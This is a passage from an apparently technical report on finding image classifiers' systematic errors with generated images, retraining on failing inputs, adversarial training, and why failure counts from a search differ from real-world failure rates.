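This means the classifier is wrong more often on images of the class that fit the description than on images of the class in general. To study one confusion, such as mistaking a fly for a bee, the tester replaces *N*(*x*) ≠ *y* with *N*(*x*) = *t*, where *t* is the wrong label.

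Wiles and colleagues counted only serious errors, in which the classifier's top three labels included neither the correct class nor a closely related one. They chose three classes at random and picked a wrong label for each by hand.

| Class and added description | Any serious error, plain prompt | Any serious error, with description | Chosen wrong label | That label, plain prompt | That label, with description |
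|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

Adding the flower to the prompt made failures about nine times as common and confusion with a bee about 500 times as common. The second ratio is so large because the plain prompt almost never led to that confusion. Wiles and colleagues generated images of flies until the classifier had labeled 20 of them as bees, which took 1.4 million images with the plain prompt and 2,800 with the flower.

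The flower lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which some researchers would not call a weakness. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) and *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) both require a drop of 20 points. But a ninefold rise in errors could matter a great deal in a safety system, so the tester has to choose a threshold that suits the task.

### Other generators, photographs and classifiers

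To check whether the flower caused errors only in Imagen's pictures, Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with 30 DALL·E 2 images per prompt. The classifier recognised 18 flies and called none a bee with the plain prompt, but recognised 14 and called nine a bee when the prompt included the flower. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose only from one to two for flies, but from four to 16 for crayfish.

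They also took 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. The number of flies labelled "bee" rose from none to two, and the number of crayfish labelled "chain-link fence" rose from none to four. The result for flies is weak evidence, because if the flower made no difference, two errors among 60 photographs would still both fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time.

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) found a similar error with a different method. It extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images, and "flower" was one of the keywords for ants that were labelled as bees by a classifier.

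Wiles and colleagues then looked in photographs for 36 more confusions from generated images. They downloaded the first 100 search results for each prompt and ran five ResNet50 networks on them. Six of the 36 confusions appeared in the photographs, and all six were more common with the added description. For example, the networks labelled 1.1% of robins and 10.3% of flying robins as hummingbirds.

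The other 30 confusions never appeared in the photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 images were too few, which is plausible for confusions that affected less than 1% of generated images. Sample size does not explain the result for white envelopes with a red dot. The classifier labelled 75% of Imagen's images of them "ping-pong ball", and at that rate it should have made about 75 errors on 100 photographs. Either the search results did not match the description, or the weakness was largely confined to generated images.

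The fly error also occurred in two vision transformers, a different kind of network. With the flower present, one mistook the fly for a bee 114 times as often, and the other 13.5 times as often. Separately, Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated images that one ResNet50 misclassified. A second ResNet50, trained from a different random start, got 78% of them wrong, and larger networks trained on more data got 39% to 53% wrong. Some of this agreement could come from faulty images, since every good classifier should be marked wrong on a picture that shows the wrong object.

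### From a description to a weakness

The procedure depends on the caption mentioning the feature that caused the error, but a caption can leave that feature out. In one image, the classifier mistook a crayfish for a chain-link fence, apparently because of a net. The caption mentioned the crayfish's colour and two antennae but not the net.

People also write misleading descriptions. Johnson and colleagues used two clustering programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group images in which a network had missed an object. They showed 20 images from each group to computer science students, who described where the network did badly. They then measured the network's accuracy on new photographs matching each description. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those tested were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random misclassified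 images.

A description that fitted its group well was no more likely than average to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two programs' groups. The programs deliberately select failures, so twenty missed trains in the rain may all fit the description "train in the rain" even if the network finds hundreds of others. Step 4 of the procedure by Wiles and colleagues addresses this by measuring failures on new images.

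The test also depends on the generator drawing what the caption describes. Wiles and colleagues checked ten images for each of 200 classes and found that 3.95% did not show the requested class, and 1.45% showed something from a different family. Both figures are higher than the 0.48% baseline failure rate for flies. If Imagen drew a bee in 0.7% of its pictures of a fly on a flower, even a perfect classifier would produce the same increase. The photographs make this explanation less likely, but checking the 20 images labelled "bee" would test it directly.

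When a program tries many descriptions, some may seem to identify a weakness only by chance. Chen and colleagues had GPT propose attributes, such as colour and background clutter, and used them to tag photographs of five kinds of bear. Their program examined combinations of three attributes shared by at least ten photographs. It found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another network trained on images and text.

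ResNet18 was right 78% of the time in Chen and colleagues' repair experiment. At that accuracy, ten photographs picked at random have about a 5% chance of containing five or more errors, enough to count as an error slice. If a program examined 10,000 unrelated groups of ten, about 480 would qualify by chance. Larger groups are less likely to qualify. The worst slices of the three classifiers overlapped by only 31%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to problems in the training data, but slices found by chance would also overlap very little.

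A tester can guard against this by choosing a description first and then testing it on fresh images. Wiles and colleagues did so for flies and crayfish, with ten runs per prompt. On average, the classifier mistook flies for bees in 0.58% of images when the prompt included the flower, and in none when it didn't. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00015).

Finally, a classifier has to respond to real images as it does to generated ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used modern generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears. Many of the results looked photorealistic, yet a neural network could easily tell them from the originals. A classifier may therefore respond to differences that people do not see.

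Generated images may also be easier to classify than real photographs. ResNet50 failed on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 0.48% of Imagen's. Unusual scenes may be missing too. The automatic search found that a green background raised failures on Persian cats to 0.64%, but it missed snow, which raised them to 8.15% when the researchers tested it themselves. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) addresses this problem by prompting a text-to-image model for specific combinations of features. Other unusual scenes appear too often in generated images. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but 9% of Imagen's were, so failure rates on generated images can't be taken as failure rates in use.

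### Clustering by features or heatmaps

The clustering method affects which failures a tester sees together. Wiles and colleagues grouped images using activations from a pretrained network. *CAFD* (2026) extracts features with VGG-16, an older image network, and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and can leave unusual images out. Both methods take features from a network other than the classifier being tested, so a buyer with black-box access to the classifier can use them.

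*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, which uses the classifier under test to group failing images. For each image, HUDD works backwards through the layers from the classifier's output, calculating how much each neuron contributed, to produce a heatmap for each layer. It then measures the distance between heatmaps and merges similar images into clusters, choosing the number of clusters beyond which adding more would not make them much tighter.

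Heatmaps can separate images that look alike but are misclassified for different reasons. If a classifier labels one fly a "bee" because of the flower and another because of its stripes, their heatmaps should differ even if a second network rates the pictures as similar. But HUDD needs white-box access to the classifier.

HUDD's groups are called "root cause clusters", but an engineer still has to work out the cause. According to *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022), the clusters have helped engineers find incomplete training sets, incomplete class definitions and limits in a simulator's controls. In the last case, the fault is in the simulator, and the classifier may need no repair.

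### Automation with vision-language models

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can now do much of the describing. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used one to compute a vector for each photograph. They subtracted each class's average vector before clustering, so that the clusters would depend more on the surroundings than on the main object. GPT-5 mini then described each cluster in five terms.

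On 887 photographs of dogs, the method found nine clusters and left 53% of the images unclustered. In the clusters that the researchers checked by hand, the leading terms fitted 79% to 100% of the images. The classifier was 90% accurate overall but 71% accurate on one cluster of 14 blurred or low-resolution pictures, where it made four errors. A classifier with 90% accuracy would make at least four errors on 14 random images about 4% of the time. Across nine clusters, the chance of at least one such result is about a third, so the weakness needs checking on more blurred photographs.

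The method was less useful on frames from three videos of military vehicles, where the clusters largely matched the videos. The classifier classified only 44% of the frames in the worst cluster correctly, and these frames came almost entirely from one low-quality video. GPT-5 mini described this cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor quality.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter out chance findings. A language model proposes descriptions of errors in object detection, and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits them. The program keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. On a benchmark of real photographs with weaknesses defined by experts, the method had an accuracy of 0.73 on its ten top-ranked examples, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. The benchmark is easier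 than ordinary testing because its makers removed all errors outside the defined weaknesses.

Chen and colleagues also had their system predict weaknesses that the available photographs had not revealed. Across 100 predictions for ResNet18, accuracy was lower, as predicted, by an average of 7.6% with one method and 18.4% with the other. Both averages are smaller than the 20-point drop that Chen and colleagues require of an error slice.

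*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that proposes a feature a classifier might rely on, generates images with and without it, and revises the proposal if the scores do not differ as expected. Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies. In ten further models with two planted features each, it found both features in 80% of cases when the model needed both, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. SAIA also reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, but the supporting test used generated images, so the finding may not hold for photographs.

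Generated images can also help a tester find real ones. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) generated images that made vision-language models report an absent object, then searched a large collection of web images for similar ones. When a real image caused the same error, the program retrieved 50 more like it and kept those that caused the error too. Across 380 kinds of object and three models, it found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images. An object detector checked that the object was absent, but it may have missed some objects, so some of these errors may not be real. Like the collections in the study by Johnson and colleagues, the clusters contain only failures, so their size alone does not give a failure rate.

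People can guide such a search too. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), Gao, Ilharco and colleagues had users describe a kind of image, mark the classifier's errors on matching web images and search for more like them. The groups users found had failure rates two to three times those of Domino's clusters. In one group, an ImageNet classifier labelled kitchen countertops as microwaves.

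### Looking for a cause in the training data

Wiles and colleagues looked for causes by comparing misclassified images with the training set. In one case, a vision transformer labelled a generated image of a mushroom as a snail. The ten training images with the most similar activations all showed snails, with features such as a human hand in the background. The ten most similar training images of mushrooms had no such background. The classifier may have learned to associate hands with snails.

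This is a plausible cause, but similarity does not prove it. For example, many flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, whose yellow and black stripes resemble a bee's. If the generator draws more hoverflies when the prompt mentions a flower, the stripes could cause the fly error and the flower might be irrelevant. To check, a tester could edit the flower out of the failing images and leave the fly unchanged. If the classifier still labels the fly a bee, the error does not depend on the flower.

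Testing whether the training data causes the weakness requires another experiment. A developer could retrain the network twice with the same settings, once with added photographs of flies on flowers and once with the same number of added photographs of flies elsewhere, and compare the results. Wiles and colleagues reduced errors by retraining on generated failures, but that result does not show which feature of the original data caused the errors. A buyer without the training data cannot run this experiment but can still establish the weakness, because measuring the two failure rates requires only the classifier's labels.

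## What retraining on failing inputs improves

A developer can retrain a sign classifier on generated images of dark, tilted 30 km/h signs without knowing why it misreads them. If the retraining works, the classifier should also correctly read similar signs outside the generated set. Experiments show large gains on new images from the same generator but much smaller gains on photographs. Few researchers have run the most useful test, which uses photographs of the kind of input the classifier got wrong.

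### From failing images to a new version

A careful developer retrains in five steps:

1. Check the label of every reported failure, and correct or discard the wrong ones.
2. Set some failing images aside before training. Keep all images made from one seed or one caption on the same side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would make the test too easy.
3. Mix the remaining failing images with the original training data.
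4. Train a new network from scratch, or continue training the old one, which is called *fine-tuning*. Leave the other settings unchanged, so that the added images are the only deliberate difference.
5. Run the old and new versions on the images set aside and on the ordinary test set.

The split in step 2 matters because a retrained network may simply memorise the added images and their labels. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) therefore recommends retesting on images that the old version got wrong but that were not used in retraining. If a buyer plans its own acceptance test, the developer must keep that test's images out of training too.

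Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022) compared three versions of steps 3 and 4 in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*. They altered training images with the fast gradient method of 2014 and retrained two networks, one for German road signs and one for six kinds of scene. The table gives the best accuracy for each version.

| Retraining | Road signs | Scenes |
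|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 47.7% |
| From scratch, on original and altered images | 96.7% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuning on original and altered images | 95.3% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuning on altered images only | 89.8% | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning on the mixture came close to training from scratch, and on road signs it reached its best result with 14,400 of the 36,366 available images. Fine-tuning on altered images alone needed only 3,500, but its score is harder to interpret because the table averages accuracy over a test set that was half ordinary and half altered images. An average of 89.8% could mean 100% on altered signs and 79.6% on ordinary ones, so a serious loss on ordinary signs could go unnoticed. With an average of 95.3%, neither half can be below 90.6%.

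### Why retraining should help

The case for retraining depends on four assumptions: the added labels are correct, the failures share a cause that the network can learn, the network learns that cause rather than an artefact of the generator, and nothing else gets worse.

Retraining on misclassified images improves a network's answers on new images only if the failures have a common cause. For example, if the training set lacked dark pictures, a few hundred dark signs may be enough to correct the network's answers on many others. Without a common cause, the network can still memorise the failures one by one.

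Generators leave faint artefacts in an image's texture that a network can detect. If every generated image in the training set is labelled "30 km/h", the network may learn to use these artefacts as a shortcut for recognising that class. Adding generated 80 km/h signs makes the shortcut useless, because the artefacts then appear in both classes.

The last premise can fail because all classes share one set of weights. Training that makes the classifier output "30 km/h" more readily for dark signs may also make it misclassify dark 80 km/h signs.

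### How wrong labels move the boundary

A classifier with a single input shows what wrong labels can do. Its input, *x*, is the share of the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 that has closed, from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). People read the digit as a 4 below 0.5 and as a 9 above it. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the most closed 4 and the most open 9 in its training data. If these are at 0.22 and 0.62, the boundary is at 0.42, and the classifier labels every 4 between 0.42 and 0.5 as a 9.

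A generator now closes the gap in a 4 step by step. It reports failures at 0.46, 0.54 and 0.60 because the classifier's output is "9" each time, while the seed's label is "4". Only the output at 0.46 is wrong. The table shows the effect of adding these images to the training data, assuming that the digits the classifier receives in use are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Added to the training data | New boundary | Digits misclassified |
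|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 | 8% |
| The image at 0.46, labelled "4" | 0.54 | 4% |
| All three, labelled "4" | 0.61 | 11% |
| All three, with correct labels | 0.50 | 0% |

If all three generated images are given the seed's label, retraining moves the boundary too far, and the classifier labels every 9 between 0.50 and 0.61 as a 4. It also labels all three generated images as 4, so a developer who scored it with the same wrong labels would record a rise in accuracy from 0% to 100%, although errors in use had increased.

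Real networks do not follow such a simple rule, but the harm can be much greater. Rauter and colleagues ruined an accurate digit network by retraining it on altered digits that kept their old labels.

Images selected because a classifier failed on them are also more likely to have wrong labels. Imagen drew an object from the wrong family in 1.45% of the images that Wiles and colleagues checked. At that rate, 145 of 10,000 generated images would show the wrong object. If a classifier misclassified 3% of the remaining images, there would be about 296 real failures. A good classifier would usually identify the object shown in the 145 wrongly drawn images, but these would count as failures too because the developer requested a different object. About a third of the reported failures would then have wrong labels, compared with 1.45% of all the images.

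### Four measures of improvement

"Retraining improved accuracy" can refer to any of four measures, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- *Repeat accuracy* is accuracy on the failing images used in the retraining. It shows only that the network has fitted them.
- *Same-generator accuracy* is accuracy on failing images from the same generator that the developer kept out of training. Memorising individual images does not raise it, but learning the generator's artefacts can.
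- *Cross-generator accuracy* is accuracy on images of the same kind from a different generator. It guards against artefacts peculiar to one generator, though two generators may have some in common.
- *Real-image accuracy* is accuracy on photographs.

Developers need to measure accuracy on real images both on the ordinary test set and on photographs of the kind of input being repaired, such as dark, tilted 30s. The ordinary test set shows whether anything else got worse, but accuracy on it may barely change even if the repair works. If dark, tilted 30s make up 0.1% of that set and the classifier misreads 10% of them, a perfect repair raises overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or about one of the 12,630 test images in the German road-sign benchmark.

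### Gains on the generator's own images

Wiles and colleagues collected 9,536 generated images that a vision transformer misclassified. They put 80% into a training set and kept 20% for testing. They then trained the same kind of network on batches of 95% ImageNet photographs and 5% failing images. Across five random starts, average accuracy on the held-out failing images rose from 5.6% to 88.1%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 82.57% to 82.11%, or about 230 more errors in 50,000 images.

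The 5.6% comes from networks trained without the failing images, so it already accounts for failures that disappear when training starts from different random weights. The added images therefore caused the rise to 88.1%, but the experiment does not show what the network learned from them. Although failing images made up only 5% of each batch, there were about 7,600 of them and 1.2 million photographs, so the network saw each failing image roughly eight times as often as each photograph.

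The test images may also have been very similar to the training images. Wiles and colleagues generated up to 1,000 images from each caption and kept some of those the classifier got wrong. If they split these images at random, the training and test sets both contained images from the same captions. A stricter test would hold out whole captions. They also did not compare the result with training on the same number of ordinary Imagen images. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from choosing failures and how much came from training on Imagen images of any kind.

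They had already found the confusion between flies and bees in images from DALL·E 2 and in photographs. They did not test the retrained network on either kind of image, so it is unknown whether it is any better at recognising a photographed fly on a flower.

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) studied which failing images to choose. Its method trains a small network to imitate the classifier's labels, then makes variants of this copy by altering its weights or neurons. It selects images that many variants label differently from the copy. The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it works with black-box access.

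In one study, researchers altered images of digits and clothing with two standard attacks, set aside a random 10% of the results for evaluation, and retrained classifiers on images selected from the rest. Changes in accuracy on the evaluation images ranged from a gain of 24.8 points to a loss of 27.6. All the losses occurred with one network, VGG-16, on digits altered by the fast gradient method.

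Rahman and Eisty conclude that their selection method generally improves accuracy more than the alternatives. It beat random selection in 16 of 24 comparisons, but its average gain over all 24 was lower (8.8 points against 11.7) because random selection avoided the large losses. Of the other eight methods they tried, only one had a higher average gain than random selection, at 13.9 points. That method is based on neuron coverage and needs white-box access. Choosing the images most likely to fail may leave a set too narrow to learn from.

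These changes are in accuracy on images generated by the same attack that produced the training images. Rahman and Eisty do not report accuracy on unaltered images after retraining, so even the successful runs may have made the classifiers worse at recognizing ordinary digits and clothing.

### Gains on ordinary photographs

Duan and colleagues made 1,000 images with ARGUS, their generator that mixes a seed's latent vector with one from another class, and added them to the original training data. They fine-tuned each network for ten epochs (passes through the data) and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set of real images. For comparison, they moved 1,000 real images from the test set to the training set and repeated the fine-tuning.

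| Added images | LeNet5 (digits) | ResNet18 (small photographs) | ResNet50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before fine-tuning | 98.12% | 85.24% | 75.52% |
| 1,000 real images | 98.21% | 85.72% | 75.79% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | 98.43% | 86.29% | 75.93% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.2 | 99.28% | 87.46% | 76.21% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | 99.18% | 88.02% | 76.47% |

On the small photographs, retraining with the ARGUS images removed up to 278 errors per 10,000 test images, while retraining with added real images removed 48. The larger gain therefore can't be explained by ten more epochs of training or by 1,000 more images of any kind. This is good evidence that generated images can improve accuracy on real photographs.

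The gain is weaker evidence for training on failures in particular. Duan and colleagues call the 1,000 images adversarial samples, but they use that term for all of ARGUS's output, and at λ = 0.1 about 70% of that output did not fool ResNet18. The gain may come from training on images that mix classes, whether or not the old network misclassified them. Retraining with 1,000 ARGUS images that the old network labelled correctly would distinguish between the two explanations.

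On photographs, the largest λ helped most, which is surprising because a larger λ makes the seed's label less reliable. This is possibly because 1,000 images are only 2% of the 50,000-image training set, so the correct labels on the other images limit the damage. On digits, λ = 0.3 did slightly worse than λ = 0.2, but the difference is only ten test images.

The next table sorts the retraining results by measure. None of the experiments reports repeat accuracy or cross-generator accuracy.

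| Experiment | Same-generator accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | 5.6% to 88.1% | 82.57% to 82.11% |
| Durán and colleagues, fine-tuning on road signs | 58.9% to 95.3%, averaged with ordinary signs | Only as part of that average |
| Rahman and Eisty | From −27.6 to +24.8 points | Not reported |
| Duan and colleagues, small photographs | Not reported | 85.24% to 88.02% |

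### Searching again after retraining

Even with a careful split, same-generator accuracy remains biased because the held-out images are all ones the old version misclassified. The new version can hardly do worse on them, but it may now misclassify other images that the old version got right.

A developer can find these by running the generator again on both versions, with the same seeds and number of queries. Suppose the old version had confirmed failures near 90 of 100 seeds. After retraining, the new version labels 88% of the held-out failing images correctly, but a fresh search finds confirmed failures near 85 of the 100 seeds. The retraining would have corrected many known failures without making new ones much harder to find. If the search instead found failures near only 20 seeds, the improvement would extend well beyond the images used in training.

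The experiments by Wiles, Duan, Rahman and their colleagues do not include such a search. For changes to pixels, much better evidence comes from *adversarial training*, which searches for new failures throughout training.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2014, and the now standard form dates from 2018. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside. In the notation used so far, with θ for the network's weights, *y*ᵢ for the correct label of image *x*ᵢ, and *L* for the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low score:

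minimise over θ: Σᵢ max *L*(*N*_θ(*x*ᵢ′), *y*ᵢ), over all *x*ᵢ′ with *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′) ≤ *r*

The inner search looks for the image with the highest loss within radius *r* of each training image, and the outer search adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those images. An exact inner search is impractical, so the program approximates it in a few steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and reverses any change beyond *r*.

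For small photographs, Huang and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 within an L∞ limit of 8/255. A pixel whose value keeps changing in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. Because the weights change during training, the program repeats the search each time it uses an image, which makes training much slower.

Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting, in which robustness on test images eventually declines even though the training loss keeps falling. The most effective remedy has been to add many images from a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues add up to 50 million to 50,000 training photographs. These are ordinary generated images, which the training program then attacks in the same way as the photographs.

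New searches still find failures after this training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained networks, each tested with a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust network for each test. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correctly classified images on which an attack succeeded.

| Test | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers overturned |
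|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ limit 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |

The improvement is large, since an ordinary network would get almost none of these images right under attack. But even after training on millions of failing inputs, a network can still misclassify slightly altered versions of a fifth of the photographs it classifies correctly. A later search will therefore probably still find failures in a network retrained on a few thousand added images.

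### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can also make networks less accurate on unaltered images, contrary to the premise that nothing else gets worse. Bunzel compared the 30 ImageNet networks in the collection with ordinary networks of the same design. The robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered photographs, with differences ranging from a 20.5-point loss to a 0.4-point gain. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 7.6 points under the L∞ limit and 3.5 under the weaker L2 limit. The CIFAR figures are less exact because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a similar design for about half the networks in the whole collection.

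The ImageNet figure may understate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a robust network. Bunzel used the accuracy that ordinary networks reach with their original training recipes, although better recipes exist. A company choosing a classifier today would compare the robust network with the best available alternative, which is 17.9 points more accurate on average.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews two explanations for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The first is that the two conflict inherently for some data distributions. The second is that networks rely on features that predict the class well but change when pixels are altered slightly, so a network that stops using these features loses accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled images in common datasets are well separated, which suggests that current training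 methods cause much of the accuracy loss, at least at the usual perturbation radii.

The gap in accuracy on ordinary photographs between robust ImageNet networks and the best ordinary networks narrowed from about 25 percentage points in 2019 to under 14 in 2024. Robust networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, compared with 87.5% for the best ordinary network at the time. For those published in 2024, the figures were 77.4% and 91.0%. Some of this progress comes from better network designs rather than better adversarial training.

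Bunzel's newest networks date from 2024, and later work has continued to raise both ordinary and robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues noticed that adversarial training makes a network's internal features less varied, while those of a diffusion model are varied and fairly resistant to small changes. They added a loss term that pushes the classifier's features towards the diffusion model's. This improved both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

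Adding a few thousand failing images should cause a much smaller loss, like the 0.46 points that Wiles and colleagues measured. Their network had to learn only one set of images, whereas adversarial training is meant to keep the label constant throughout a ball around every training image.

### Hard images and easy ones

Recent experiments on generated training data are relevant to the other premises, though most did not select images that a particular classifier had failed on. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) comes closest to retraining on failures. Its method generates challenging images while the network is training, instead of preparing a fixed set beforehand. On ImageNet, it achieved better accuracy than earlier methods with far less data and computation.

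Generated images that are easy to classify seem to improve a classifier little, because training on images far from the decision boundary barely moves it. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports limited gains from adding generated images to the training data of a classifier for categories of trauma, and adding more did not reliably help. In DINOv2's feature space, the generated images were easier to separate into classes than the real ones.

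Failing inputs avoid this problem, since the classifier has already got them wrong. But an image can be hard to classify because its label is wrong or because it contains an artefact, and training on such images does harm. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier may learn signs of an image's source instead of a tumour, and that the risk grows with the share of generated scans. In that study, adding generated scans blurred the decision boundaries of one type of classifier, a random forest using fixed image features. Selecting the most typical-looking scans did not guarantee useful training data.

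More realistic generators don't always produce better training images. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 text-to-image generators released between 2022 and 2025. For each generator, they trained a ResNet-50 only on its images (500 for each of 200 ImageNet classes) and tested it on photographs. When the prompts contained only the class name, accuracy fell as the generators got newer, even though the newer ones followed prompts better.

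To find the cause, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some networks on depth maps, which show shapes without texture, and others on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show texture but almost no shape. Training on generated images instead of photographs harmed the networks that used shape much less than those that used texture. Newer image generators also produced a narrower range of images. Detailed captions helped, but the researchers wrote them from real photographs, which a developer short of photographs would not have.

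The training data for these networks contained no photographs, so the results exaggerate the danger for a developer who adds 5% generated images to a large collection of real ones. The results are still a reason to measure a retrained network's accuracy on images from other generators, because a network that has learned one generator's textures should do worse on another's images.

Generated images can help most where real ones are scarce. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) added generated faces to the training data of two networks that classify photographs of patients. Over three training runs each, average accuracy per class on real photographs rose from 87.2% to 89.2% for one network and from 64.0% to 69.4% for the other. The mixture of real and generated images that gave the best accuracy per class did not give the best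 overall accuracy, so a developer trying to improve accuracy on a rare class should decide beforehand which figure matters.

The study also checked whether test photographs had leaked into the generated training images. None of the 1,727 generated faces was an exact copy of any of the 558 real test photographs, and the generated faces were typically less similar to the test photographs than real training photographs of other patients were. This check cannot rule out that the generator had been trained on photographs of the test patients. The same problem can affect any developer who retrains with a generator built on data someone else collected.

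## Why the number of failures found is not a failure rate

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on which photographs a developer tests it on. It looks much worse on a set full of dark, wet scenes than on a set of clear ones. A failure rate avoids this problem by weighting each kind of image by how often it appears in use. A search for failures instead looks for images that the classifier gets wrong, however rare they are.

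### An average over the images met in use

The *failure rate* of a classifier is the probability that it gives the wrong label to the next image it receives in use. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability, under the operational distribution, that the next image is *x*. Let fail(*x*) be 1 if *N*(*x*) ≠ *O*(*x*) and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) · fail(*x*), over all possible images *x*

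Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the same quantity as an integral and call it the probability of misclassification per input. It depends on how the classifier is used as well as on the classifier itself, so the same sign classifier can have different failure rates in two countries.

The *yield* of a search is the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the search produces image *x*, the expected yield is

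yield = Σ *q*(*x*) · fail(*x*)

The two formulas differ only in their weights, but an effective search makes *q*(*x*) large exactly where fail(*x*) is 1.

Suppose that 1% of the signs a car meets are seen at night in rain, and that the classifier misreads 40% of these and 0.5% of all others. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.895%, or about nine errors per 1,000 signs. If a developer draws half of a test suite from each group, the classifier will misread 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 20.25% of the test images, nearly 23 times the true rate.

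The suite would also exaggerate the benefit of a repair. If retraining cut the failure rate on rainy nights to 0.5%, the share of failing images in the suite would fall to one-fortieth of its old value, but errors on the road would fall by less than half.

The gap is just as large in experiments. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods of choosing which images, texts or Android apps to label from a large unlabelled collection. Each method chose 50 to 200 inputs at a time, 125 on average. The method that found the most classifier failures measures how unusual an input's neuron activations are, and it picked about 105 misclassified inputs on average. The classifiers' accuracy on the inputs it chose differed from their accuracy on the whole collection by 73 percentage points. With random selection,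 the difference was about two points.

### Random samples and the rule of three

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate *R* is to draw *n* images at random from those the classifier receives in use, have people label them, and calculate the share it misclassified. This estimate equals *R* on average and has a variance of *R*(1 − *R*)/*n*.

If no image fails, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. When the failure rate is *R*, the chance that *n* independent images all pass is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

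(1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, if a classifier has no failures on *n* randomly sampled images, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 images, the bound is about 0.1%, because a classifier with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such samples. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16%.

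An upper bound on the failure rate matters most when the sample is small. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) drew repeated random samples of digits to test a network with 99.05% accuracy. With a small labelling budget, 18 of 30 samples (60%) contained no failures, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. This is about what chance predicts for samples of 50, the smallest size they used, because each has a 62% probability of containing no failures (0.9905⁵⁰ ≈ 0.62). For such a sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, which is imprecise but correctly includes the true rate of 0.95%.

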